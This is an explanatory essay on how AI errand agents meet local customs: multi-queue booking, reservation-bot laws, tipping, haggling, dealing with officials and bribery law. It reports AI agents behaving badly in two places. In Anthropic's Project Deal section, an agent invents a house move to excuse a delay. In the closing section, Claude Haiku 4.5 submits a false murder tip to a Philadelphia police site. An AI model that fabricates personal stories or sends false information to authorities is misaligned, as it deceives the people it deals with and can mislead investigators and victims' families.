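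Problems start when an agent joins several queues for the same errand. On Freakonomics Radio, the economist Steven Landsburg pointed out that people who join a line don't fully consider how much they delay everyone who arrives later. A person can stand in only one line at a time, which limits the delay they cause. An agent can join the waitlists of 20 restaurants for a single dinner and turn down 19 tables, and each of those 19 restaurants then has to contact the next party and wait for an answer. The agent could instead act more like a considerate diner by joining only one or two lists and leaving any remaining list as soon as it gets a table.

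### Rules for reservation, ticket and appointment bots

The New York State Senate's *Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act*, which took effect on 17 February 2025, bars outside websites, apps and other internet services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations unless the restaurant has agreed in writing. It does not ban the resale of reservations as such. According to Mondaq's *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations*, the governor, Kathy Hochul, said the law would end a "predatory black market". The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, with a new violation for each restaurant and each day, according to FindLaw's *Unauthorized restaurant reservations*. A later bill, which Smith Moses (2025) lists as signed, amended the provisions on violations.

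The law contains no mention of bots or AI. Its definition of a reservation service includes any internet service that "offers or arranges for" a booking and doesn't belong to the restaurant's owner, which could describe an errand agent. But an agent that books one table for its own user isn't obviously listing, advertising, promoting or selling anything. A developer that advertised tables at a particular restaurant, or charged a fee per table, would be at greater risk. The law also doesn't stop an agent from holding two tables overnight. A booking platform's terms may be stricter, as Resy's are.

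The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 comes closer to banning queue-jumping. It makes it illegal to bypass the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their purchase limits or their rules about the order of purchase. It applies to people who plan to attend the event as well as to resellers, so an agent buying one concert ticket for its user could break the law if it bypasses those controls to get ahead.

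Those controls often include an online waiting room, a page that holds visitors back when too many arrive at once. Some waiting rooms put everyone who arrives before the sale in a random order and place latecomers behind them, so an agent gains nothing by arriving a few milliseconds before a person. It could still improve the user's chances by entering under several identities, which sellers try to prevent by requiring an account or limiting each customer to one place. To queue fairly, an agent should enter once, wait, and let the user take over if the site asks for proof that a human is present.

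In March 2025, the US embassy in India announced that it was cancelling about 2,000 visa appointments made by bots and suspending the scheduling privileges of the accounts involved. An applicant who used an agent to book a visa appointment could lose it and be unable to book another.

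## When is a tip expected, and when is a price open to haggling?

Customers pay the listed price in some places, while in others they tip after the service or haggle before they buy. An errand agent that pays a driver in Tokyo and a rug dealer in Istanbul needs to know which custom applies to each, and it usually can't tell from a booking form or an asking price.

### Comparing tips across countries

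In an early study, Michael Lynn, a professor of consumer behaviour at Cornell University, compared tipping customs for 33 service occupations with personality scores across 21 countries. Times Higher Education reported that Britons tipped workers in 23 of the 33 occupations, Americans in the most and Icelanders in hardly any. Tipping was more common in countries where people were more outgoing and more anxious. Lynn suggested that outgoing people tip to show off, while anxious people tip because they worry about how the staff will treat them.

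A count of tipped occupations doesn't measure how much people tip. Twenty-one countries is also a small sample for the number of explanations researchers have tried, so some will fit by chance. Lynn and his colleagues have tested national values, status seeking and the need for power, among others, and Lynn and Starbuck (2015), in *Tipping customs*, considered attitudes to tipping and sensitivity to duty and social pressure.

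Lynn returned to the problem in a 2025 paper, which his *Tipping Bibliography* lists as a critical review of how to measure and predict national differences. In April 2026, on the *Tip or skip?* episode of the American Psychological Association's podcast Speaking of Psychology, he still held that people in more extroverted countries tip more often and leave more. But Americans are only somewhat more extroverted than average, and they tip far more than anyone else. He suspects that American labour law is the reason, but calls this speculation because one unusual country can't settle the question.

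A more direct method is to ask diners what they just paid. For *Restaurant tipping in Europe*, Gössling, Fernandez and colleagues (2020) sent students into the centres of seven cities on June evenings in 2018. The students stopped people who had eaten out and asked only the local residents, 1,779 in all, about the bill and the tip.

| City | Diners who left a tip | Average tip as a share of the bill, counting those who left nothing |
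|---|---|---|
| Freiburg, Germany | 96.7% | 7.5% |
| Malmö, Sweden | 82.8% | 9.1% |
| Seville, Spain | 66.3% | 2.3% |
| Lausanne, Switzerland | 66.1% | 3.3% |
| Haarlem, Netherlands | 55.5% | 4.6% |
| Aix-en-Provence, France | 39.9% | 2.0% |
| Bergen, Norway | 14.3% | 2.0% |

To follow a tipping norm, an agent needs to know how many people tip as well as how much they leave. In Bergen, six out of seven diners left nothing, and the rest left €5.38 on average, nearly twice as much as tippers in Freiburg. An agent that added Norway's average tip of 2% to the bill would do what hardly any diner in Bergen does.

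A tip may need to be in cash. In every country studied, diners were more likely to use cash for the tip than for the bill. In Seville, nearly half paid the bill by card, but every tip was in cash. Gössling and colleagues think customers want the money to reach the waiter directly, or expect that nobody will tax it. An agent with a virtual card can't leave a cash tip, so it should tell the user to bring cash.

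The survey covers one city per country, and in most cities only 25% to 40% of eligible people agreed to take part. It also describes residents at dinner, and waiters may expect something different from tourists. A later study of 1,458 guests in five European countries, *To tip or not to tip?* (2024), found that income and payment method best predicted whether someone tipped, while the size of the bill best predicted how much they tipped.

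### What a tip does under different wage laws

US federal law lets employers pay tipped workers as little as $2.13 an hour, a minimum unchanged since 1991, according to *The Tipping Game* (Allegretto, 2023). If tips don't bring a worker's pay up to the ordinary federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, the employer must cover the shortfall.

If a waiter's tips average $3 an hour, the employer must pay $4.25 and the waiter earns $7.25. If the tips average $10, the employer pays only $2.13 and the waiter earns $12.13. The first $5.12 an hour in tips therefore reduces what the employer has to pay without raising the waiter's income, and anything above that goes to the waiter. Sablik (2024), in *Tipping*, a history for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports Lynn's argument that competition forces most restaurants to pass the savings on to customers as lower menu prices. A customer who eats at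 those prices and leaves no tip pays less in total than the restaurant assumed when it set them.

Many states set a higher minimum wage for tipped workers than the federal tipped minimum. But the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2022) counted 43 states where the tipped minimum was below the state's ordinary minimum, and estimated that tips made up about 62% of servers' incomes nationwide. Lynn (2020) found that customers tip a lower percentage in states where tipped workers earn higher wages. The data are correlational, so they don't prove that customers are responding to the wage.

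In the seven European countries, menu prices include service and employers pay waiters a full wage. In Norway, for example, a new waiter earned at least €16.85 an hour in 2019. A tip there adds to a wage the waiter can already count on, and a customer who doesn't tip has still paid for the service.

Wage law can't fully explain tipping customs, however. Restaurant wages and the cost of eating out are similar in Norway and Sweden, yet 14% of diners tipped in Bergen and 83% in Malmö. Gössling and colleagues could not explain the difference. An agent that inferred the custom from the local minimum wage would be badly wrong about one of these countries.

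On an errand, an agent would use wage law mainly to interpret the user's budget. If the user allows $100 for dinner in Chicago, the agent should look for a meal that costs about $80 before the tip, or perhaps less to leave room for tax. In Bergen, it can spend the full $100 on the meal.

On Speaking of Psychology, Lynn said that the size of the bill explains about 70% of the differences between tips in American restaurants, while diners' own ratings of the service explain about 4%. Yet most people say they tip according to the quality of the service. An agent that followed this stated rule and cut the tip because the food arrived late would give service more weight than diners do.

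### How the custom moves

Tipping came to the United States from Europe, where it had annoyed people for centuries. Guests in sixteenth-century English houses gave money to their host's servants, and by the eighteenth century the servants demanded it. Guests who refused might find their horses injured, according to Sablik. When a group met in London in 1764 to discuss ending the custom, servants threw rocks through the windows.

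Americans at first saw tipping as a habit of aristocrats. In his 1916 book *The Itching Palm*, the activist William R. Scott called every tip in the United States "a blow at our experiment in democracy". Six states made tipping a crime between 1909 and 1915. People mostly ignored the laws, and all of them were gone by the end of the 1920s.

Historians disagree about why the custom spread anyway. Wealthy Americans copied it on trips to Europe after the Civil War. Employers such as the Pullman railway company paid Black workers, many of them freed slaves or their descendants, too little to live on without tips. Hotel managers had long discouraged diners from tipping for a better cut of meat, which they saw as attempted bribery, but after Prohibition ended their alcohol sales in 1920, they came to welcome tips as a way to hold down wages. The customary restaurant tip rose from 10% in the first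 half of the 20th century to 15% by the 1980s, and 20% is now common.

Meanwhile, the custom had weakened in Europe, and Europeans complained that American tourists were spoiling it by tipping too much. In *Tipping went from 'un-American' to unavoidable, economist says* (Viviani, 2026), an economist at Texas A&M University points out that Americans and foreigners have swapped roles.

Payment screens now spread tipping even without tourists. Companies that supply card terminals build a tip request into the checkout, and a business that doesn't want it has to switch it off. The marketing researcher Ismail Karabas told DW's *Tipflation* (2025) that many businesses never did. The suppliers charge a fee on each transaction, so larger tips earn them more. A café in a country with little tipping can end up asking for 15%, 20% or 25% because it kept the terminal's default settings. Nobody seems to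 have measured how often this happens or how much it has changed tips outside the United States.

Screens also put more pressure on customers than a tip jar does, for two reasons that Lynn gave on Speaking of Psychology. Customers can ignore a jar, but to refuse on a screen they have to press "no tip". A screen also hides what others have given, which a jar roughly shows, so customers assume that a request must reflect a new norm. They are often wrong. Almost every American restaurant now asks for a tip on takeaway orders, but only 22% of customers say they usually leave one.

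In Bicchieri's terms, the screen shows what the business would like, not what other customers do, so an agent should treat a tip request as weak evidence of a local norm. The agent has an advantage over a person at the counter because no queue or barista is watching it choose. But it could do more harm. In the economist Ofer Azar's model, some customers enjoy giving more than the expected minimum, and the minimum gradually rises to match. If a popular agent accepted the middle option on every screen, it could raise expectations in the same way as the American tourists, and local customers would have to pay more or look stingy.

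People seem able to avoid this when they know the custom. Brewster and Lynn (2019), in *The Tipping Behavior and Motives of US Travelers Abroad*, asked Americans about hypothetical trips and found that they adjusted their tips to each country's norms. The European complaints make it less certain that they do so with a real waiter.

Tip requests that come before the service are a particular problem for an agent that books ahead. A study by Lu Lu and two colleagues found that they often make customers uncomfortable, especially if the customers can't see the work, according to Temple University (2025). The optional tip box for the driver in Tokyo is one such request. Lynn names Japan among the countries where tipping is rare, and the *List of tipping customs by country* also reports that tipping is not the practice there, so the agent should leave the box empty. If a tip turns out to be expected,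 the user can still give the driver one at the end of the evening, but asking for a tip back would be awkward.

### The bargaining range

A tip usually adds at most a fifth to what the customer pays, while haggling can change the price by half. Haggling works only if the buyer's maximum price is higher than the seller's minimum. Negotiation researchers call the bargaining range between those two prices the zone of possible agreement.

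Suppose the Istanbul dealer would accept as little as $1,200 for the rug and the Chicago user would pay up to $2,000. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than no sale. At the asking price of $1,900, the dealer gets $700 more than the minimum and the user pays $100 less than the maximum. At $1,600, each gains $400.

Neither side knows the other's limit, so the opening figures matter. If the agent offers $900 and the two sides eventually meet halfway between that and $1,900, the user pays $1,400. If the agent opens at $1,300, the halfway point is $1,600. The lower opening saves the user $200, provided the dealer keeps talking after an offer $300 below the least they would accept.

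The user's limit can also change. If the shop next door has a similar rug for $1,500, the user has no reason to pay more than that here, and the range shrinks to $300. The agent would be wrong to assume that the user values this rug at $2,000 just because that is their budget.

### What an asking price means

In *The Bazaar Economy* (1978), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz drew on his fieldwork in the Moroccan town of Sefrou to explain why people haggle. He argued that reliable information is scarce in a bazaar, where goods vary in quality and buyers can't easily find out what others have paid. People cope by returning to traders they know, a habit he called clientelization, and by bargaining. They bargain over more than the price, since a trader can keep the price the same and offer more cloth, better cloth or longer to pay.

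Geertz distinguished extensive search, asking many sellers a few questions, from intensive search, asking one seller many questions. Extensive search works well for new cars because two cars of the same model are alike. With used cars, a buyer learns more by inspecting one closely than by collecting ten prices. Geertz thought the bazaar was more like the used-car market. Errand agents are very good at extensive search, but buying a handmade rug calls for intensive search, and an agent can't inspect the knots on the back of the rug.

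In this setting, the buyer and seller use the asking price as a starting point for learning about the goods and each other. The anthropologist Fuad Khuri, in *The Etiquette of Bargaining in the Middle East* (1968), argued that bargainers use courtesy to remove suspicion and build trust, which can lead to a lasting relationship between customer and trader. An agent that sends only numbers omits much of this courtesy. It also has to recognize when an offer is only a courtesy, as with the ritual refusal of payment in Iran.

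Sellers may also base an asking price on what they think the buyer will pay. In *Gender Differences in Bargaining Outcomes*, Castillo, Petrie and colleagues (2013) had men and women bargain for taxi rides in Lima. Drivers quoted men higher prices and turned them down more often. In a second experiment, passengers signalled how much they valued the ride before negotiating, and this difference disappeared. The drivers had apparently been using passengers' sex to estimate what they would pay. A rug dealer may make a similar estimate from an English-language message sent by an American's AI agent, and an agent that mentions the $2,000 budget tells the dealer how much the buyer is prepared to spend.

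To tell whether a price is open to haggling, an agent needs to know the kind of shop as well as the country. The user in Chicago, for example, lives in a city where people haggle over cars but pay the marked price for milk. In *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent testers with identical bargaining scripts to dealerships around Chicago, and the dealers quoted lower prices to white men than to women or Black men.

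At a supermarket, the marked price is normally final, and the cashier has no authority to change it. Offering half the price would waste the cashier's time and hold up the queue. In a small shop where the owner sets fixed prices, the same offer might also suggest that the owner overcharges.

On eBay, sellers can make it explicit that a price is open to haggling by inviting offers on an item. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) studied more than 25 million such listings in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. Buyers and sellers tended to answer one concession with another, and they favoured offers halfway between the previous two. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) found that eBay items priced at exact multiples of $100 attracted lower offers but were more likely to sell, which suggests that sellers use round numbers to show they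 are flexible.

The rug's price of $1,900 is a multiple of $100, but eBay's customs may not hold in an Istanbul shop. This research doesn't establish the right first offer for the rug, but it supports starting cautiously by asking whether the price is negotiable and asking about the rug itself before naming a figure.

### What happens when an agent bids with ten sellers?

Where haggling is the custom, a buyer can usually ask questions, admire the goods and leave without buying. But dealers may hold a buyer to a price they name, and in most legal systems a definite offer can become a binding contract once it is accepted. Geertz noted that people in the bazaar bargain both to test the market and to conclude a sale, and tend to do so with different traders for each purpose. A visitor who doesn't know the signs can seem ready to buy when they only mean to test the market.

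An agent can make this mistake ten times in a minute. Suppose it offers $1,400 to ten dealers for ten similar rugs, and each has an independent 30% chance of accepting. There is a 97% chance that at least one accepts, but also an 85% chance that two or more do. The user wants only one rug, so the agent will probably have to back out of at least one accepted offer.

If the agent makes the same offers one at a time and stops at the first acceptance, it still has a 97% chance of getting a rug. It needs about three offers on average and never has to go back on one. The only drawback is the wait, which the agent could shorten by putting a deadline on each offer, such as the close of business that day.

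Asking all ten dealers for a price first is easier to defend because a question doesn't commit anyone, although mass enquiries could still discourage dealers from quoting honestly. The agent can reduce this risk by choosing three or four suitable rugs before contacting anyone. It should also tell the other dealers when the user has bought one, and it should not invent a rival offer to push a price down. Some people do bluff when they haggle, but a dealer can't read an agent's face or remember it as an unreliable customer.

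### Project Deal

AI agents have already haggled with each other. *Project Deal* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price and in what bargaining style. Each agent then bargained in the company's chat system with $100 to spend. The agents did not consult their users during the bargaining or before closing a deal, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment.

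The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Participants rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants made about two more deals when they had Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large for a market with a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

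Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. With a sample this small, the survey may have missed a difference that some people noticed. But a seller who gets $38 for a bike normally can't find out that another agent would have got $65.

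Users' instructions about negotiating style made less difference than the choice of model. One participant asked for an agent that colleagues would see as nice "and not a haggler", while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". After adjusting for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on prices or on the chance of a sale. It notes, however, that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that prompting affects how agents perform. If Anthropic's result holds elsewhere, users can ask for a courteous agent without getting a much worse price.

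All the participants were volunteers from one San Francisco office. They shared an employer and had reasons to stay on good terms, and models from the same company acted for both buyer and seller. The experiment shows that agents can complete a haggle between people who broadly agree on how haggling should go, but it can't show how a Claude model would fare with a dealer in Istanbul, where buyer and seller may disagree about what an opening offer means.

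While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, an agent explained its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human online. The colleagues could laugh about the invented move, but if an agent told the same story while haggling, a dealer who lowered the price out of sympathy would have been cheated.

### SocialReasoning-Bench

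Project Deal compared one model with another. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* measures how much of the bargaining range an agent wins for its user. In its marketplace test, a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent over one product for up to ten rounds. Each side has a private limit. The seller speaks first and always asks for more than the buyer's maximum, so the agent has to bring the price down. The main score is:

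outcome = (buyer's maximum − price paid) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

A score of 1 means the user paid the least the seller would take, and 0 means the user paid the most they were willing to pay. In the rug example, paying $1,600 would score 0.5 and paying the asking price of $1,900 would score about 0.13.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini 3 Flash also playing the seller. The agents closed nearly every deal, but all four models scored at or near zero, paying almost exactly the most the user had allowed. Instructions to fight for the best possible outcome helped a little, with GPT-5.4 improving the most, by 0.12.

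A second score compares each of the agent's moves with what a competent negotiator would have done, such as gather information and open with a favourable price. GPT-4.1 did poorly on both scores in 95% of the marketplace tasks. In roughly 90% of tasks, the other three followed a sensible process but still got a poor price. Developers have since released stronger models, so current agents may do better.

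The two experiments are less comparable than they first seem. Participants in Anthropic's Project Deal thought their agents' deals were fair, while Microsoft's buyers conceded nearly the whole bargaining range. But buyers in Project Deal could go to another seller, whereas each of Microsoft's tasks had only one. Perceived fairness also differs from the share of the range each side won, which Project Deal's participants never saw.

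The outcome score has a drawback as a guide to good conduct, because it counts every dollar taken from the seller as an improvement. An agent with a perfect score would leave each dealer with the bare minimum. In a bazaar where a good haggle ends with both sides content and the customer coming back, locals might find that greedy. Microsoft acknowledges that its measures leave out relationships and that its scenarios are in English and centred on American business, although norms of negotiation vary widely. The benchmark can detect an agent that lets its user down, but a test of local norms would also need the sellers' views.

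### What the agent needs from its user

For tips, a standing preference is usually enough. A user might tell the agent to follow local custom up to 20% and to ask if it can't find out the custom. The agent can add a tip in Chicago, add none in Tokyo, and suggest that the user carry a few euros for tips in Seville. Users who want to give more than custom requires, or to refuse on principle, can say so once. An agent should not drop an expected tip merely to stay within budget, since the user may never learn that the waiter lost pay. The same preference should not cover money for an official, which may be a bribe.

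Before an agent haggles, the user needs to give it a spending limit, but Microsoft's results show the danger of giving only a limit. An agent that pays up to its limit would spend all of a $2,000 budget on a rug. The user should also give a price they would be pleased with, such as $1,400, and say whether they would rather overpay slightly than risk offending the dealer. The agent can report what similar rugs cost so that the user can judge the result.

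The agent also has to consult its user at the right moment. Muse checks with its user before making a purchase, which works for a shop with fixed prices. When haggling, the agent can commit the user earlier, by naming a figure that the dealer might accept. If the dealer agrees to $1,400 and the user in Chicago then decides against the rug, the agent has already made an offer in the user's name. It should get the user's approval for that figure before sending it to the dealer in Istanbul.

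## How do people deal with offices and officials, and what may an agent copy?

Local knowledge helps an errand agent at a consulate, as it does in a rug shop, even though the consulate publishes its list of documents, its fee and its opening hours. People who have dealt with an office before know things the website leaves out, such as whether a phone call helps and which missing paper the clerk will overlook. An agent can copy some of what they do without harming anyone, but some of their other practices are crimes.

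### Why the written procedure is incomplete

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people face to face. He argued that their everyday decisions and routines in effect become the policy, whatever the official rules are. They have too many cases and too little time, and their instructions often conflict. They cope by sorting people into types, taking easy cases first and giving less information to people who don't ask for it.

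Suppose the Chicago user's consulate requires "proof of funds". One clerk accepts a printed bank statement, while another wants the bank's stamp on it. The rule doesn't mention stamps, so both clerks are following it. An agent can't learn from the website which clerk the user will meet, but it can suggest bringing a stamped copy.

This discretion also affects manners, since applicants are often deferential to a clerk who could make things easy or difficult for them. An agent that quotes the regulations may be right and still lose the user some of the clerk's goodwill. But applicants may defer only because they fear a refusal, so their deference doesn't prove that they approve of how the office treats them.

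Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the burdens of dealing with government into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists and how to get it. Compliance costs include gathering documents, paying fees, travelling and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and feeling at an official's mercy. They argue that these burdens often result from political choices and fall hardest on people with the least money, the least education or the worst health.

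An errand agent could sharply reduce the first two burdens, which is a strong reason to let people use one. It can also shift those burdens to officials. An agent can write a twelve-page letter of complaint in seconds, but a clerk needs twenty minutes to read it.

### Titles, reminders and signatures

Forms of address are among the easiest customs for an agent to copy, and getting them right harms nobody. In 1967, Bror Rexed, the new head of Sweden's medical board, announced that he would call his staff by their first names and use the informal "du". Swedish offices now generally use "du" with the public also. A letter to a German office normally uses the formal "Sie", and many writers include the recipient's doctoral title. In Japan, an office often prints a modest suffix after its own name on a reply envelope, and the person replying crosses it out and writes a respectful one.

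Reminders are harder, because silence means different things in different offices. In France, two months without an answer counts as approval for many applications, but as refusal for a long list of exceptions. In Germany, an applicant can generally go to court if an authority has no good reason for failing to decide within three months. In other places, a file may sit until somebody comes to ask about it. An agent that sends a polite weekly reminder everywhere would be a nuisance in some offices and too passive in others.

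Customs around paperwork also change. Estonians can use nearly all public services online, and agencies there are not supposed to ask for information the state already holds. Japan required a personal seal for thousands of official procedures until 2020, when the government began dropping the requirement for almost all of them. An agent relying on a 2019 guide would tell its user to get a seal for procedures that no longer require one.

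Offices also differ on who may act for another person. In Japan, a friend with a signed letter of authority can collect many kinds of certificates. The US State Department lets someone else help with the online form for a visitor's visa, but the applicant normally has to name the helper and click the signature button personally. An errand agent can prepare that form but shouldn't sign it.

In some countries, people already hire human errand agents for official business. Brazilians pay a *despachante* to handle paperwork, and Saudis pay a *mu'aqqib*, roughly "one who follows up", to take documents through government offices. A study in Delhi shows the danger of an AI agent simply copying the methods of local professionals. *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2007) followed 822 people who wanted a driving licence. Many hired agents who had arrangements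 with officials. Most of those who got a licence never took the official driving test, and more than half failed an independent one. Hiring such an agent was ordinary in Delhi, but it put other people on the road at risk.

### When is it fair to use a connection?

Many languages have a word for getting something done through people. *Wasta* in Arabic means both a go-between and that person's influence. *Guanxi* in Chinese means relationships that carry long-term obligations to return favours. The Brazilian *jeitinho* is a "little way" around an obstacle and often relies more on charm and sympathy than on an existing relationship.

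Words such as *wasta* and *jeitinho* cover several kinds of conduct, which local people judge very differently. Cunningham and Sarayrah's *Wasta* (1993) distinguishes a go-between who settles a dispute from one who obtains a benefit for somebody. The Brazilian anthropologist Lívia Barbosa placed *jeitinho* between a favour, which people approve of, and corruption, which they condemn. British people talk of "pulling strings", so an agent should not assume that connections matter only in Amman, Shanghai or São Paulo.

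The effect on other people helps to distinguish these cases. A cousin who explains which form to use, or a neighbour who goes along to translate, takes nothing from anyone. But if the cousin works at the ministry and moves the user's file to the top, every applicant below it waits longer. People may resent this even if they do it themselves, because they fear that applicants without a connection will never be served. Jordan has made it an offence for officials to accept *wasta* that defeats someone's right or validates something unlawful.

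An errand agent with access to the user's address book may find that a former classmate of the user works at the consulate. It should ask the user before writing to the classmate, because the user would owe the classmate for any favour and the agent can't judge what the classmate may want in return. Asking which document the consulate needs would be easier to justify than asking for an earlier appointment.

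Asking for leniency can also be fair. If the user's bank statement will arrive a day late, the agent can explain why and ask whether the office would accept it late. The clerk can use the discretion Lipsky described. The agent must not invent a sick mother to win sympathy, even where applicants often do.

### Payments to officials

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 bans bribing foreign officials to win or keep business. It has an exception for facilitation payments, which speed up or secure a "routine governmental action", such as processing a visa or connecting a telephone. The exception depends on the purpose of the payment and has no dollar limit. If the Istanbul dealer's American shipping company paid a customs officer $50 to process correct papers sooner, the payment might qualify, but it would not if the $50 were for accepting a false invoice.

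The exception applies only to the American statute, so the payment can still be a crime where the officer works. A tourist's private bribe usually falls outside the statute because no business is involved, but local law may still forbid it.

The UK Bribery Act 2010 has no exception for facilitation payments, and it can apply to what British citizens and residents do abroad. An individual can go to prison for up to ten years. When a British court considers whether an official abroad was expected to act properly, it asks what a reasonable person in the UK would expect. It must disregard local custom unless the written law of the official's country permits or requires the conduct. An agent acting for a British user therefore can't rely on evidence that everyone pays at that office.

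Enforcement has become less predictable in the United States. President Trump paused new investigations under the American law in February 2025, and the Justice Department ended the pause in June with new guidelines. At the start of 2026, prosecutors had instructions to focus on cases involving cartels, harm to American companies, national security or serious misconduct, and to give less attention to routine business practices. A prosecution over one small payment looks unlikely, but the statute hasn't changed, and a later administration could still bring charges over payments made now.

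British prosecutors also have discretion. Their guidance treats a single small payment as a reason against prosecuting, and repeated or planned payments as a reason in favour. A traveller who panics and hands over £20 has made a single small payment, but if an agent has a standing instruction to pay whenever an official hints at it, its payments are planned.

Even where bribes are common, people often dislike them. Surveys cited in *Bribing to Queue-Jump* (Drichoutis, Grimm and Karakostas, 2020) found that one in four people worldwide had to pay a bribe in 2016. People most often said they paid to "speed things up". Businesspeople often said that everyone else was doing it, and many people in badly funded, highly corrupt systems saw no other way to get a service. These answers suggest that many people pay because they feel trapped.

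In *Blurred Boundaries*, the anthropologist Akhil Gupta (1995) described two young villagers in northern India who tried to bribe a land official so clumsily that the men in the office laughed at them. Gupta concluded that paying a bribe takes practice and social skill. A language model could probably learn the right phrases and amounts from stories like this one, but knowing them would not make the payment acceptable.

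An errand agent should not offer, hint at or make such a payment. If an official asks for money, the agent can ask for the published fee and a receipt, and tell the user what happened. But a user whose safety is at risk needs advice from a lawyer or their own embassy more than a payment tool.

### Diplomats and their parking tickets

Researchers can test whether people take their habits abroad by comparing people from many countries who face the same rules. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) does this with the parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore the fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million.

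Fisman and Miguel compared diplomats' unpaid parking tickets from 149 countries with each country's score on a 1998 corruption index, adjusting for the number of diplomats. Diplomats from more corrupt countries left more tickets unpaid. In the statistical model, a country with Norway's corruption score would have about 80% fewer violations than one with Nigeria's. The pattern also held for tickets issued at night and away from the UN, so the demands of the job don't explain it.

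A country's reputation for corruption was still a poor predictor of unpaid tickets per diplomat, with a simple correlation of only 0.18. Kuwait had the worst record, with 249 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, although the index rated it less corrupt than average. Turkey had no unpaid tickets, but only because its diplomats paid the many fines they received.

In October 2002, the city gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with unpaid tickets. Violations fell by about 98%. Kuwait's rate dropped from 249 per diplomat to 0.15, and Nigeria's from 59 to 0.44. In this setting, enforcement had a larger effect than differences between countries.

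Before then, diplomats broke the rules more often the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, although they started from a very low level. Fisman and Miguel suggest that diplomats learned they could get away with it. The evidence for the difference between countries is weaker than for the overall rise, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared diplomats with their own earlier behaviour.

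The study can't fully separate a diplomat's conscience from fear of embarrassment at home. Either way, diplomats arrived with a restraint that New York did not impose, and for some of them it faded over time.

### Greeks and Germans in the same queue

The parking study observed real behaviour, but the diplomats differed in many ways besides nationality. Drichoutis and colleagues ran a more controlled study in laboratories in Athens and Nuremberg. They divided 604 participants into groups of four, each with one official and three civilians queuing for a service. In each of the game's 24 rounds, the civilian at the front earned 100 units, worth €2, and then went to the back.

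A civilian in third place could pay 20 units to jump to the front for the next round. The civilian in second place could pay the same amount to protect their turn. If both paid, chance decided who went first. The official had to accept every bribe, and nobody could be caught. The researchers calculated what players would earn over the whole game:

| Civilians who always bribe | Earnings of each briber | Earnings of each non-briber |
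|---|---|---|
| None | – | 800 |
| One | 960 | 600 |
| Two | 960 | 0 |
| All three | 493 | – |

A player who cares only about money should always bribe. But if everyone bribes, each civilian ends up with 307 units less than if nobody did. An honest player grouped with two bribers earns nothing, so even people who dislike bribery can end up paying bribes.

In 2019 Germany ranked as the world's 9th least corrupt country and Greece as the 60th, so the researchers expected the Greeks to bribe more. In the first round, civilians in all-Greek groups were about 27 percentage points more likely than those in all-German groups to pay a bribe to jump the queue, but by the tenth round the Germans had caught up. Over the whole game, civilians bribed 68% of the time in the Greek groups and 62% in the German groups.

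The two nationalities paid to protect their places at similar rates throughout, although the researchers had also expected the Greeks to do this more often because they had longer experience of corruption. The early gap came from attempts to push ahead. Players of both nationalities became more likely to bribe after someone had jumped ahead of them.

Some groups included one civilian from the other country. Only that person knew who the foreigner was, so they had no reputation to gain, but these foreigners were about 7 percentage points less likely to bribe. The researchers interpret this as consideration for the majority. The result is encouraging because it suggests that visitors may not exploit local customs, but it comes from one experiment with university students.

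Because real officials can refuse a bribe and real applicants can go to prison, the game doesn't measure how often Greeks or Germans bribe anyone in real life. It does show that when two nationalities face the same incentives, a difference between them can fade within ten rounds because the more honest group changes its behavior.

Judging by the two studies, a country's reputation for corruption gives an agent little reason to bribe officials there. The studies also suggest that if an agent stores lessons about which methods worked, and offices rarely punish duplicate applications or exaggerated claims, its behavior could drift as the diplomats' did. Neither study involved AI, so this possibility needs testing.

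### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had instructed the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where police collect information from the public. The model filled in the form, indicating that it might know something about a murder listed there.

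The site's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They first learned of it on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, when Anthropic told them, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). In their statement, the police said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

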